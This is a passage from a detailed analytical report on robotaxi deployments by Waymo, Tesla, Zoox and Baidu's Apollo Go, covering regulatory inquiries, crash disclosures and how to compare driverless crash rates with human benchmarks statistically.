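Waymo is under pressure to expand quickly, though. Electrek reports a target of one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, about twice what Waymo had reached by early December. Hawkins reports in *Waymo's robotaxis are coming to three new cities* that the company had already said it would expand faster when it named San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit as its next cities. In mid-August it was promising to launch in San Diego "later this summer", which would have made the employees-only stage shorter than six weeks.

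Waymo announced driver removal for San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver in one post, and opened to the public in three of them on the same day. The shared dates are the strongest reason to doubt that local results decided each launch, because cities that differ in rainfall, altitude and traffic are unlikely to be ready at the same time. There are innocent explanations. The cities that were ready first may have waited for the others so that Waymo could hold one launch, though nobody outside the company can check this. San Diego also had to wait for the state's approval in August.

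More evidence probably allowed Waymo to shorten the stages, and its growth target probably made it keen to do so. Data could show whether it shortened them too much. It would help to have the targets for each city, the dates Waymo set them, and a list of every launch it postponed because a city missed one. It would also help to know what share of safety-driver takeovers in each new city had no match in the scenario library. That share was 25 percent in the check for San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. If it had fallen to 2 percent by San Diego, six weeks would look reasonable, but a share still at 20 percent would mean Waymo had been opening cities before it knew what situations its cars would meet there.

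Counting frequent events would give the quickest answer. Waymo reported 161,824 remote assistance stops in California between July and September, or 4.9 per thousand miles. At that rate, the fifty cars in the earlier example would need help about 1,400 times in their first eight weeks. If they handled the new city half as well, they would need help about 2,700 times, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The comparison would have to allow for any change in how readily the cars request help, a problem that also made takeover counts unreliable. It would also need figures for each city, but Waymo's mileage page covers only five of the fifteen, and none of those five first opened to the public in 2026.

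## Tesla, Zoox and Apollo Go: other ways of ordering the steps

Waymo's first public riders near Phoenix travelled with a safety driver at the wheel. Tesla's first public riders, in Austin in June 2025, had less protection, with only a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. Zoox's car has no driver's seat, and the company gave free rides while it waited for federal permission to charge. Baidu's Apollo Go became China's largest robotaxi service, but about a hundred of its cars stopped in traffic on one evening in March 2026.

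### How Tesla removed its monitors

Tesla at first limited its Austin service to invited riders and later opened it to anyone with its app, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Within weeks of the launch, videos showed the cars braking suddenly and driving on the wrong side of the road, and NHTSA contacted Tesla about them.

Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026. It started rides without monitors in Dallas and Houston in April, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. Tesla therefore appears to have started driverless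 rides in five new cities before it finished removing monitors in Austin, its first city.

A few driverless cars in each of six cities will drive on a wider range of roads than the same total number in one city. But each city's record builds up slowly, and staff have to learn to rescue stuck cars in six places at once.

Tesla shortened its service hours before extending them. The service had run until 2 a.m. for much of the previous year, but in early September, with most monitors gone, it closed at 10 p.m., according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). If Tesla cut the hours to compensate for removing the monitors, that was sensible. By 19 November, the service ran around the clock in every city, as Loynds (2026) reported in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*.

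The Cybercab joined the Austin fleet on 3 September. Texas had 45 Cybercabs registered at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times, and 463 by 25 October. Tesla also has Cybercabs with steering wheels and pedals, which test drivers use in cities such as Philadelphia. These test cars have the same body as the ones that will carry passengers, which is an advantage over Zoox's adapted Toyotas.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla still has a person at the wheel because it lacks the permits to run driverless cars. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) attributes this to a legal requirement for a safety driver, which is only partly right, since Waymo runs driverless cars on the same streets. Tesla's Bay Area rides operate under the type of permit limousine companies use, and they may not count towards the test miles Tesla would need for driverless permits.

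### Targets and results

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in 2025 that the service would reach half the American population by the end of that year. Jacobs (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports both that promise and a later one of seven more markets in the first half of 2026. CBS News reports a third, attributing it to the financial analyst Dan Ives.

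| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin with monitors, the Bay Area with drivers |
| Seven more markets by mid-2026 | Two by then and three more in July; Phoenix and Las Vegas still waiting in late October |
| Half of US states by the end of 2026 | Driverless rides in Texas and Florida by early December |
| All-night service "next month or so", promised on 4 September | Running by 19 November |
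| Cybercabs in Dallas in November | Running by 2 December |

Tesla kept or nearly kept its short-term promises but fell far short of its large ones. That record is a reason to discount its next promise, though missing a target is not a safety failing, and launching an unready service to meet one would be much worse. In October Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving work, said he saw a clear path to millions of vehicles "in the coming months", according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). At the time, the Texas register listed fewer than 1,000.

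Some of the millions of robotaxis would be customers' own cars, which Tesla expects to start adding to the fleet around the second quarter of 2027. According to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026), Elluswamy also conceded that the main obstacles were still technical, though he thought they might become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027.

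### What a million miles can exclude

In late July, Tesla claimed 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Six weeks later, it claimed one million miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). Tesla supplied both figures and judged which incidents were notable.

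If the million miles really contained no serious event, the rule of three excludes any rate above 3 per million miles. A car that averages one serious crash every 200,000 miles would almost certainly have had one by then, but a car that averages one every 500,000 miles would still have a 14 percent chance of having had none. For deaths, the bound is about 275 times the American rate, so the record is practically useless for estimating the risk of a fatal crash.

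In October Tesla published a fuller safety report covering 3.1 million driverless miles up to the 18th. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) relays the report's figures, which include no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Tesla also estimated the number of each that human drivers would have had over the same distance. From those estimates one can calculate how likely it is that human drivers would have had none of these by luck.

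| Outcome | Tesla's estimate for human drivers over 3.1 million miles | Chance of none in 1 million miles | Chance of none in 3.1 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | 5 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Airbag deployment | 4.1 | 27 percent | 2 percent |
| Pedestrian or cyclist struck | 0.52 | 85 percent | 59 percent |

If the estimates are right, the September milestone was weak evidence and the October figures are much stronger, at least for injuries and airbag deployments. The zero for pedestrians and cyclists is still almost no evidence, because human drivers would also record zero more often than not.

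The injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It leaves out, for example, a crash Tesla describes in which a vehicle hit an SUV and threw it against a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and one person went to hospital. It seems fair not to blame the robotaxi, but human drivers also get hit while waiting at stop signs, so the comparison holds only if the estimate of 9.1 leaves out the same kind of crash.

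It is unclear whether another case belongs in the driverless total. In September, a Tesla Model Y drove over a pothole near a Dallas work zone at about 29 mph, and one of its two riders later reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, which draws on NHTSA's files. Tesla may not count hitting a pothole as a collision, or a monitor may have been on board, which would exclude the trip.

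The 3.1 million miles are also unevenly spread across cities and weather. Tesla drove 68 percent of them in Austin and only 46,262 in Miami, where a clean record rules out only rates above 65 events per million miles. It drove 113,000 miles in rain, where a clean record rules out only rates above about 27 per million. The software also changed during this period, as Tesla was merging parts of a new version, v15, into the fleet's software.

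On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. The live counter on Tesla's safety page stood at 3.6 million on 25 October, so reaching 10 million without monitors by then would have required about 1.2 million miles a week, more than twice the pace of late October. That is possible with a larger fleet and all-night service, but Tesla would have to publish the split between supervised and unsupervised miles to settle the question.

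Tesla could not have based its decision to remove the first monitors on these miles, because it drove all of them afterwards. The figures from before January are worse. Jacobs reports nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, all with a monitor on board, and compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla, because its reports include contacts that nobody would call the police about. Even so, the cars averaged a crash about every 55,000 miles over those months, which ended two months before Tesla began sending cars out without monitors.

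### What Tesla discloses about its crashes

Companies have to report robotaxi crashes to NHTSA, and Tesla's total rose from 14 in January 2026 to 22 in July and 43 in the November release. Driverless mileage grew eightfold in the third quarter alone, so the higher total doesn't show that the cars got worse. Most of the crashes were minor. Electrek calculated that the median speed just before them was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, as reported in UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026). None happened on a highway, because Tesla's driverless service mostly keeps to slow streets in limited areas. The company plans to move to faster roads, and this record can't show how the cars will perform there.

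Until May 2026, outsiders could learn little more about Tesla's robotaxi crashes than the speed and the object struck, because Tesla had asked NHTSA to withhold the descriptions as confidential business information. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that, according to the unredacted descriptions, a remote operator was driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025, one operator took over a stuck car and drove it over a kerb into a metal fence.

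By October the reports contained five such crashes, all at 9 mph or less where the speed is known, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Remote takeovers that go well never produce a crash report, and Tesla doesn't disclose how many there are, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

Tesla's operators steer and accelerate remotely, so some of its driverless miles still depend on a human driver. This practice is unusual. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that its remote staff advise the software but don't drive, except that a trained employee can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 mph. Waymo said nobody had used this exception outside training.

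Tesla has continued to redact crash reports in another part of the federal data. By November it had reported eight Cybercab crashes, four in the Austin robotaxi service and four with test drivers at the wheel. NHTSA files the test-driver crashes under driver assistance, along with those of customers' cars. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) reports that the robotaxi crashes happened at 5 mph or less without injuries, while the test crashes include two minor injuries and a 53 mph collision with a car on a Philadelphia highway. The public can read how a Cybercab in the robotaxi service rolled off a kerb at 3 mph, but Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four test crashes.

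A crash count also misses dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In September someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and supplied three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency began evaluating the petition on 9 October, with no crashes or injuries alleged. Such complaints deserve early attention because a car can speed past a school hundreds of times before a child steps into the road.

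### The customer fleet as evidence

Unlike Waymo, Tesla has data from customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. The system had 1.74 million active subscriptions in October. Tesla says cars using it have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to the company.

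A fleet this large is very good for finding rare situations. If one driver in a million meets a horse on a slip road, Tesla may well have a recording of it the next day. The fleet's collision rate is much less useful as evidence for removing a monitor because, like supervised test miles, it measures the software and an attentive human together. The owner can also switch the system off when the road gets difficult, which leaves the hardest miles out of the record.

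Motorhead argues that the record is getting worse. Non-highway crashes with airbag deployments rose 186 percent in a year, to 414 between January and September, and highway ones rose 160 percent, to 536, while subscriptions grew by only 67 percent. The comparison is suggestive, but subscriptions don't measure miles driven, and city driving also grew from 36 to 42 percent of the total. City streets are harder, so the average could get worse even if the software improved everywhere.

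The fatal crashes would be the most informative, but the public knows little about them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deaths reported in federal filings that list one of Tesla's systems as engaged. Redactions again limit what the public can learn about the causes.

### Zoox and the federal exemption

Zoox's vehicle faced a legal obstacle that Tesla's Model Ys did not. Federal safety standards require equipment for a human driver, such as mirrors and a brake pedal. A manufacturer that can't meet a standard may ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. Zoox got one for demonstrations in 2025 and used it to give the public free rides, as Levin describes in *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*.

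To charge fares, Zoox needed a broader exemption under a rule called Part 555. It applied in August 2025, arguing that having to comply would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as compliant ones. NHTSA agreed after eleven months. The exemption took effect on 31 July 2026, and paid rides in Las Vegas could begin on 10 August, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026).

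The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA waived several rules, including those on wipers, mirrors, sun visors, manual brake controls and the placement of airbag labels. In return, Zoox must send the agency detailed data on crashes, other safety incidents and how the software performs on the road. NHTSA can use the data to decide whether to extend the exemption.

None of the waived rules tests whether the software detects a cyclist, so the exemption's value as a check on the driving comes from the reports and the cap, which limits how many people an unsafe fleet could endanger. NHTSA also doesn't grant these exemptions freely. Cruise applied for one for the Origin, its shuttle without a steering wheel, and never got it.

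### The Cybercab's missing brake pedal

Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal safety standard rather than asking for an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles on the day the first Cybercabs went into service. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards don't apply to the car.

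The brake pedal is the hardest requirement for Tesla. Under one standard, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no such control. Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026) reports that NHTSA followed its first inquiry with an order containing 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath by the end of September.

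The requests suggest that NHTSA expects two possible defences. Tesla might argue that a rule about a driver's foot can't apply to a car without a driver. Or it might have certified the car with temporary pedals and then removed them, in which case NHTSA wants to know whether removing them broke the ban on disabling safety equipment. Tesla answered, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

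In International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says the Cybercab could not meet the standards under any reasonable reading. In the same article, Koopman expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" that regulators might need years to resolve while the cars kept driving.

Leaving out the pedals makes sense, since a pedal protects nobody in a car where no one could press it, and NHTSA is rewriting its standards on brakes, wipers, lights and mirrors. But the agency said the old standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). By self-certifying the car, Tesla also avoided having to argue for its overall safety in advance, the extra reporting, and the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla has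 an obvious reason to avoid that limit, because it talks of millions of vehicles.

Zoox had once certified its own vehicle too. NHTSA closed its inquiry into that certification in August 2025, after Zoox met a list of requests, according to Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026). So the Tesla inquiry could also end quietly, with Tesla applying for an exemption, but by then the company would already have carried passengers in the cars for months.

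### Apollo Go's stop in Wuhan

Apollo Go has hundreds of cars in more than a dozen Chinese cities. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of them stopped in the streets of Wuhan, some on elevated ring roads. The cars had lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, and their software's minimal-risk procedure was to halt where they were. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that this led to several rear-end collisions. One rider spent nearly two hours on a viaduct and got no help through the car's emergency button or phone. Traffic police had to get people out. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

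A company can hire enough remote assistants for the usual number of stuck cars, but when the cars' shared connection fails, every car needs help at once and the assistants can't reach any of them. If the sensors, steering and brakes still worked, the cars should have been able to leave the traffic lane on their own. Years of ordinary driving in Wuhan would not have revealed the problem unless somebody had deliberately cut the connection.

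Baidu suspended the Wuhan service, and most of the cars were still parked under covers in July. The national government froze new licences in April, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze stopped companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting test projects or entering new cities. Chinese licences evidently control fleet size, unlike California's deployment permits. Companies uninvolved in the outage also had to stop growing, though Pony.ai and WeRide kept their existing services running.

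By 23 July China was authorising robotaxis again, as San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. Officials had meanwhile finished drafting a mandatory national standard that addresses the fault. It requires the car to work out a reasonable response with its onboard system when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

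## Comparing driverless crash rates with those of human drivers

Researchers judge a driverless fleet's crash record by comparing its crash rate with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles. They calculate the fleet's rate by dividing the number of crashes above a chosen severity by its mileage. Most of the studies concern Waymo, because for years no other company published enough driverless mileage.

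Calculating crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers is easy. Most of the work in comparing them is making sure that both rates cover the same kind of crash in the same kind of place.

### Building a human benchmark

A fair comparison uses a human crash rate that counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each of them crashed after 100. A robotaxi that collides with someone outside its fleet after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but its crash rate looks twice as high when compared with one crash in 200 miles.

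In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Drivers covered 3.2 trillion miles that year, so the rate was 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Jacobs compared Tesla's early record with a human rate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which is close to the lower figure. Counting crashes rather than crashed vehicles may therefore have made Tesla look worse than it was.

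The crashes being compared must also be similar in severity. Waymo compares crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag, or caused a serious injury or death, because robotaxi reports and police records both cover these fairly well. Minor collisions, which made the comparison with Tesla's early record unfair, are common. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the speed of each vehicle involved by less than 1 mph.

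Waymo calculates human crash rates from police records and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then adjusts those rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For example, if human drivers crash 8 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the outskirts, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown, their citywide rate is 3.2. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 6.2. If that fleet had 5 crashes per million miles, it would look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it.

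The last correction is for crashes that drivers never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes. Waymo therefore counts every 68 reported injury crashes as 100 when calculating the human rate, but makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes. Without the correction, the newest human injury rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 percent below the human rate instead of 82 percent.

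The choice of area can matter much more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) built its own benchmark for the study of 50 million driverless Waymo miles mentioned earlier. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used police records for whole urban areas, without weighting the areas by where Waymo drove or adding unreported crashes to the human count. The table gives each benchmark's human injury crashes per million miles, though the two cover somewhat different years.

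| City | IIHS benchmark | Waymo benchmark | Waymo benchmark without the correction for unreported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 4.56 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes accounts for almost all of the difference between Waymo's benchmark and the IIHS rate. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the IIHS rate even without the correction. The most likely reason is that the IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city. Waymo's benchmark is probably the closer match, but the company's claim of 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on it. Measured against the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, the reduction is 64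 percent.

### The federal crash reports

The robotaxi crash data in these comparisons come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes while driving automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, so the order does not require companies to report mileage.

At first companies had to report any physical contact, and one reported that a car had scraped its undercarriage while turning into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage, similar to the thresholds for police reports, which are typically about $1,000. A fleet that drove the same way as before would therefore have reported fewer crashes after that. Total crash counts from before and after the change are not comparable, but counts of crashes involving injuries or airbag deployments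 should be, because companies had to report those throughout.

Even after the amendment, crash reporting still differed between robotaxis and human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that a company risks its business if it breaks the order, while a driver may not report a crash to avoid a higher insurance premium. Robotaxis also carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so even a minor collision can exceed the damage threshold.

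Teoh and colleagues used reports from July 2021 to December 2024, all before the amendment. Removing duplicate reports of the same crash reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human driving, or weren't really crashes, which left 736. The three researchers read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the door. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

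This method is subjective, and companies had redacted part of nearly every description, as Tesla later did more thoroughly. Mentions of police in the federal data support the method, because they appear in 16 percent of the incidents the researchers had judged too minor to report, 42 percent of the uncertain cases and 68 percent of the clearly reportable ones.

The result depends on which incidents are counted. At the IIHS benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 203 police-reported crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles.

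| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Compared with 203 for human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Every reported contact on a public road | 372 | 84 percent more |
| Reportable to the police, including maybes | 64 | 68 percent fewer |
| Clearly reportable to the police | 25 | 88 percent fewer |

Headlines about robotaxi crash totals may make the mistake shown in the first row, which compares robotaxi crashes as minor as scratches with human drivers' police-reported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used the comparison in the middle row, which counts every doubtful case against Waymo.

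### From 7 million miles to 271 million

*Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers Waymo's driverless record in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. The summary on Waymo's site gives 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85 percent. Jang cites an 80 percent reduction from the same study. The two percentages differ by about one crash, because human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over 7.1 million miles and Waymo had three or four.

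Insurance claims data don't depend on whether a crash was reported to the police. Di Lillo and colleagues, in a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims by other people over 25.3 million driverless miles. According to Jang, there were nine claims for property damage, 88 percent fewer than for human-driven vehicles in the same areas, and two for bodily injury, 92 percent fewer. Those percentages imply that human drivers would have produced about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance.

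The injury result is impressive but imprecise, since two claims are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 70 to 99 percent. Claims counts depend on who is liable as well as on how often cars crash, so they measure something slightly different from police records.

By January 2025 Waymo had driven 56.7 million miles, enough for researchers to divide its crashes into eleven types. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent), and 91 percent fewer airbag crashes of the same type (76 to 98 percent). Human Progress lists the study's reductions for crashes involving pedestrians (92 percent), cyclists and motorcyclists (82 percent each), and single vehicles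 (93 percent). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries.

Driverless cars did not have a significantly higher rate of any crash type than the human benchmark. This is reassuring for common types, but the study could have missed even a large increase in a rare type.

Waymo's latest data runs through June 2026 and covers 271.3 million miles in five areas. Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, which readers can use to calculate the crash counts.

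| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 percent |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent |

The reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 percent in Waymo's data through December 2025 to 94 percent in the March 2026 update (Waymo, 2026), and then to 95 percent. The latest figure is based on only three serious crashes, and its interval runs from about 85 to 99 percent, so a change of one or two points is not meaningful by itself.

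### Working out the confidence interval

The main table in the IIHS study contains the counts behind such intervals. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Over Waymo's 49.96 million miles, that rate would produce 4.06 × 49.96, or about 203 crashes. Waymo had 64, so the ratio is 64/203, or roughly 0.316.

The count of 64 could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance. If crashes happen independently, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 1/√64, or 0.125. The human count is so large that it adds practically nothing to the uncertainty. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e<sup>1.96 × 0.125</sup>, or 1.28, gives a 95 percent interval of 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the one Teoh and colleagues publish. Waymo's cars therefore had about 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, if the benchmark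 and the judgements about reportability are right.

Waymo's mileage in the same table is too low to support an equally firm conclusion about deaths. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over those 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, they would have had 1.1 over Waymo's mileage. The researchers found no fatal crash in the reports, but human drivers would have had a 33 percent chance (e<sup>−1.1</sup>) of having none over the same distance.

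The ratio for deaths is 0/1.1, or zero, and the method above fails because it would divide by zero. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of 3.69 for the true average when the count is zero. Dividing that by 1.1 gives an interval for the ratio from 0 to about 3.3. A record of no deaths over 50 million miles is therefore consistent with Waymo's cars having a fatal crash rate anywhere from zero to more than three times that of human drivers.

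The newer mileage narrows this considerably. At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crash involvements in 271.3 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but doesn't publish them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The table shows what different counts of fatal crash involvements would mean.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, if the count were | Ratio to human drivers | 95 percent interval |
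|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.004 to 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.04 to 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 1.47 |

With zero or one fatal crash, Waymo's cars would be significantly less likely than human drivers to be in a fatal crash. With two, the interval would include the possibility of no difference. One speeding driver who ran into a stationary robotaxi could therefore change the conclusion, because these comparisons count every crash regardless of blame. The true human rate for Waymo's mix of cities may also differ from the IIHS average, which would change the results in every row.

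The low number of serious crashes is encouraging but indirect evidence about fatal crashes. The human benchmarks imply that roughly one in ten crashes with a serious injury or worse is fatal. At that proportion, Waymo's three such crashes would correspond to about 0.3 fatal crashes, compared with six for human drivers. But the proportion could differ for a fleet that has different kinds of crashes.

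Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations include only crashes that human drivers had, they can show that the software avoids human mistakes but can't reveal fatal crashes that only software would cause.

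### Which crashes remain

Waymo's cars have reduced some types of injury crash far more than others, according to its data through June 2026.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96 percent |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48 percent |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent |
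| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 82 percent |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59 percent |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82 percent |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. This would be consistent with software that rarely runs a red light or drives into a pole but can do little about a driver approaching from behind.

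Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied this mix of crash types without using mileage, so the method can include companies that don't publish their miles. For each crash type, it divides the type's share of a fleet's crashes by its share of human crashes. If left turns across oncoming traffic accounted for 3 percent of robotaxi crashes and 10 percent of human ones, the ratio would be 0.3. The ratio can't show which group crashes more often, because one type's share also falls when other types become more common.

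Jang assembled 2,450 federal crash reports from 2021 to 2026. The main analysis used 828 of them because the data on human drivers, a national sample of police-reported crashes, ended in 2024. Up to 576 of the 828 involved driverless cars, depending on the definition of "driverless". An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the companies' descriptions and assigned each crash to a federal category.

Jang then repeated the comparison with different definitions of a reportable crash, including an objective one based on injuries, tows and airbags. Two differences held under every definition. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of automated-car crashes than of human crashes (0.23 to 0.46 times as large), and so did single-vehicle crashes (0.19 to 0.56 times). In rear-end crashes that met the objective definition, the automated car struck another vehicle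 about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck it. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal, because every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

The AI model's coding is a weak point, since it chose the right crash type in 74 percent of the cases that Jang could check. For single-vehicle crashes, the model found every known case and wrongly added some others, so its errors biased the results against the finding. The federal data can't be used to check its coding of turns across a path. For errors to account for the result for these turns, the model would have had to miss more than half of all such crashes, which seems unlikely but not impossible.

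Some apparent findings disappeared when Jang changed which tows counted. When any tow made a crash count as serious, backing crashes looked ten times as common among automated cars. But companies often tow a robotaxi because it can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes remained.

### Whether the comparison is fair

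All seven people who wrote the 7.1-million-mile study listed Waymo addresses, and Waymo selects and publishes the data on its safety page. Waymo's main defence is that journals reviewed the methods and anyone can download the crash list and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is stronger support, because researchers outside the company used a different method and still found 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

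The institute is not fully independent of Waymo. Teoh and Kidd had earlier helped to write a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees, and they had to take the mileage from Waymo. But if there were no real reduction, Waymo would have had to report more than three times its real mileage to produce the 68 percent figure, which would be hard to hide because California also collects mileage figures. Companies could more easily slant their descriptions of crashes. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed the automated car striking the other vehicle, Jang's model detected this from the company's description in only seven. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require monthly mileage from every company and limit redactions, which would remove much of the dependence on company accounts.

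The average human driver is also a lower standard than a careful driver, and Streetsblog USA (2026) called it far too low. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Di Lillo and colleagues did compare Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were almost the same, at 86 percent for property damage and 90 percent for bodily injury.

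To match Waymo on the newest figures, a careful driver would need to have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the average driver. Some people may manage that in city traffic, but it is a demanding standard. The comparison shows that replacing the present mix of drivers with Waymo's cars would probably reduce injuries. It doesn't establish whether the software meets a rule such as Great Britain's "careful and competent" driver test, because a careful human might still have avoided some of Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

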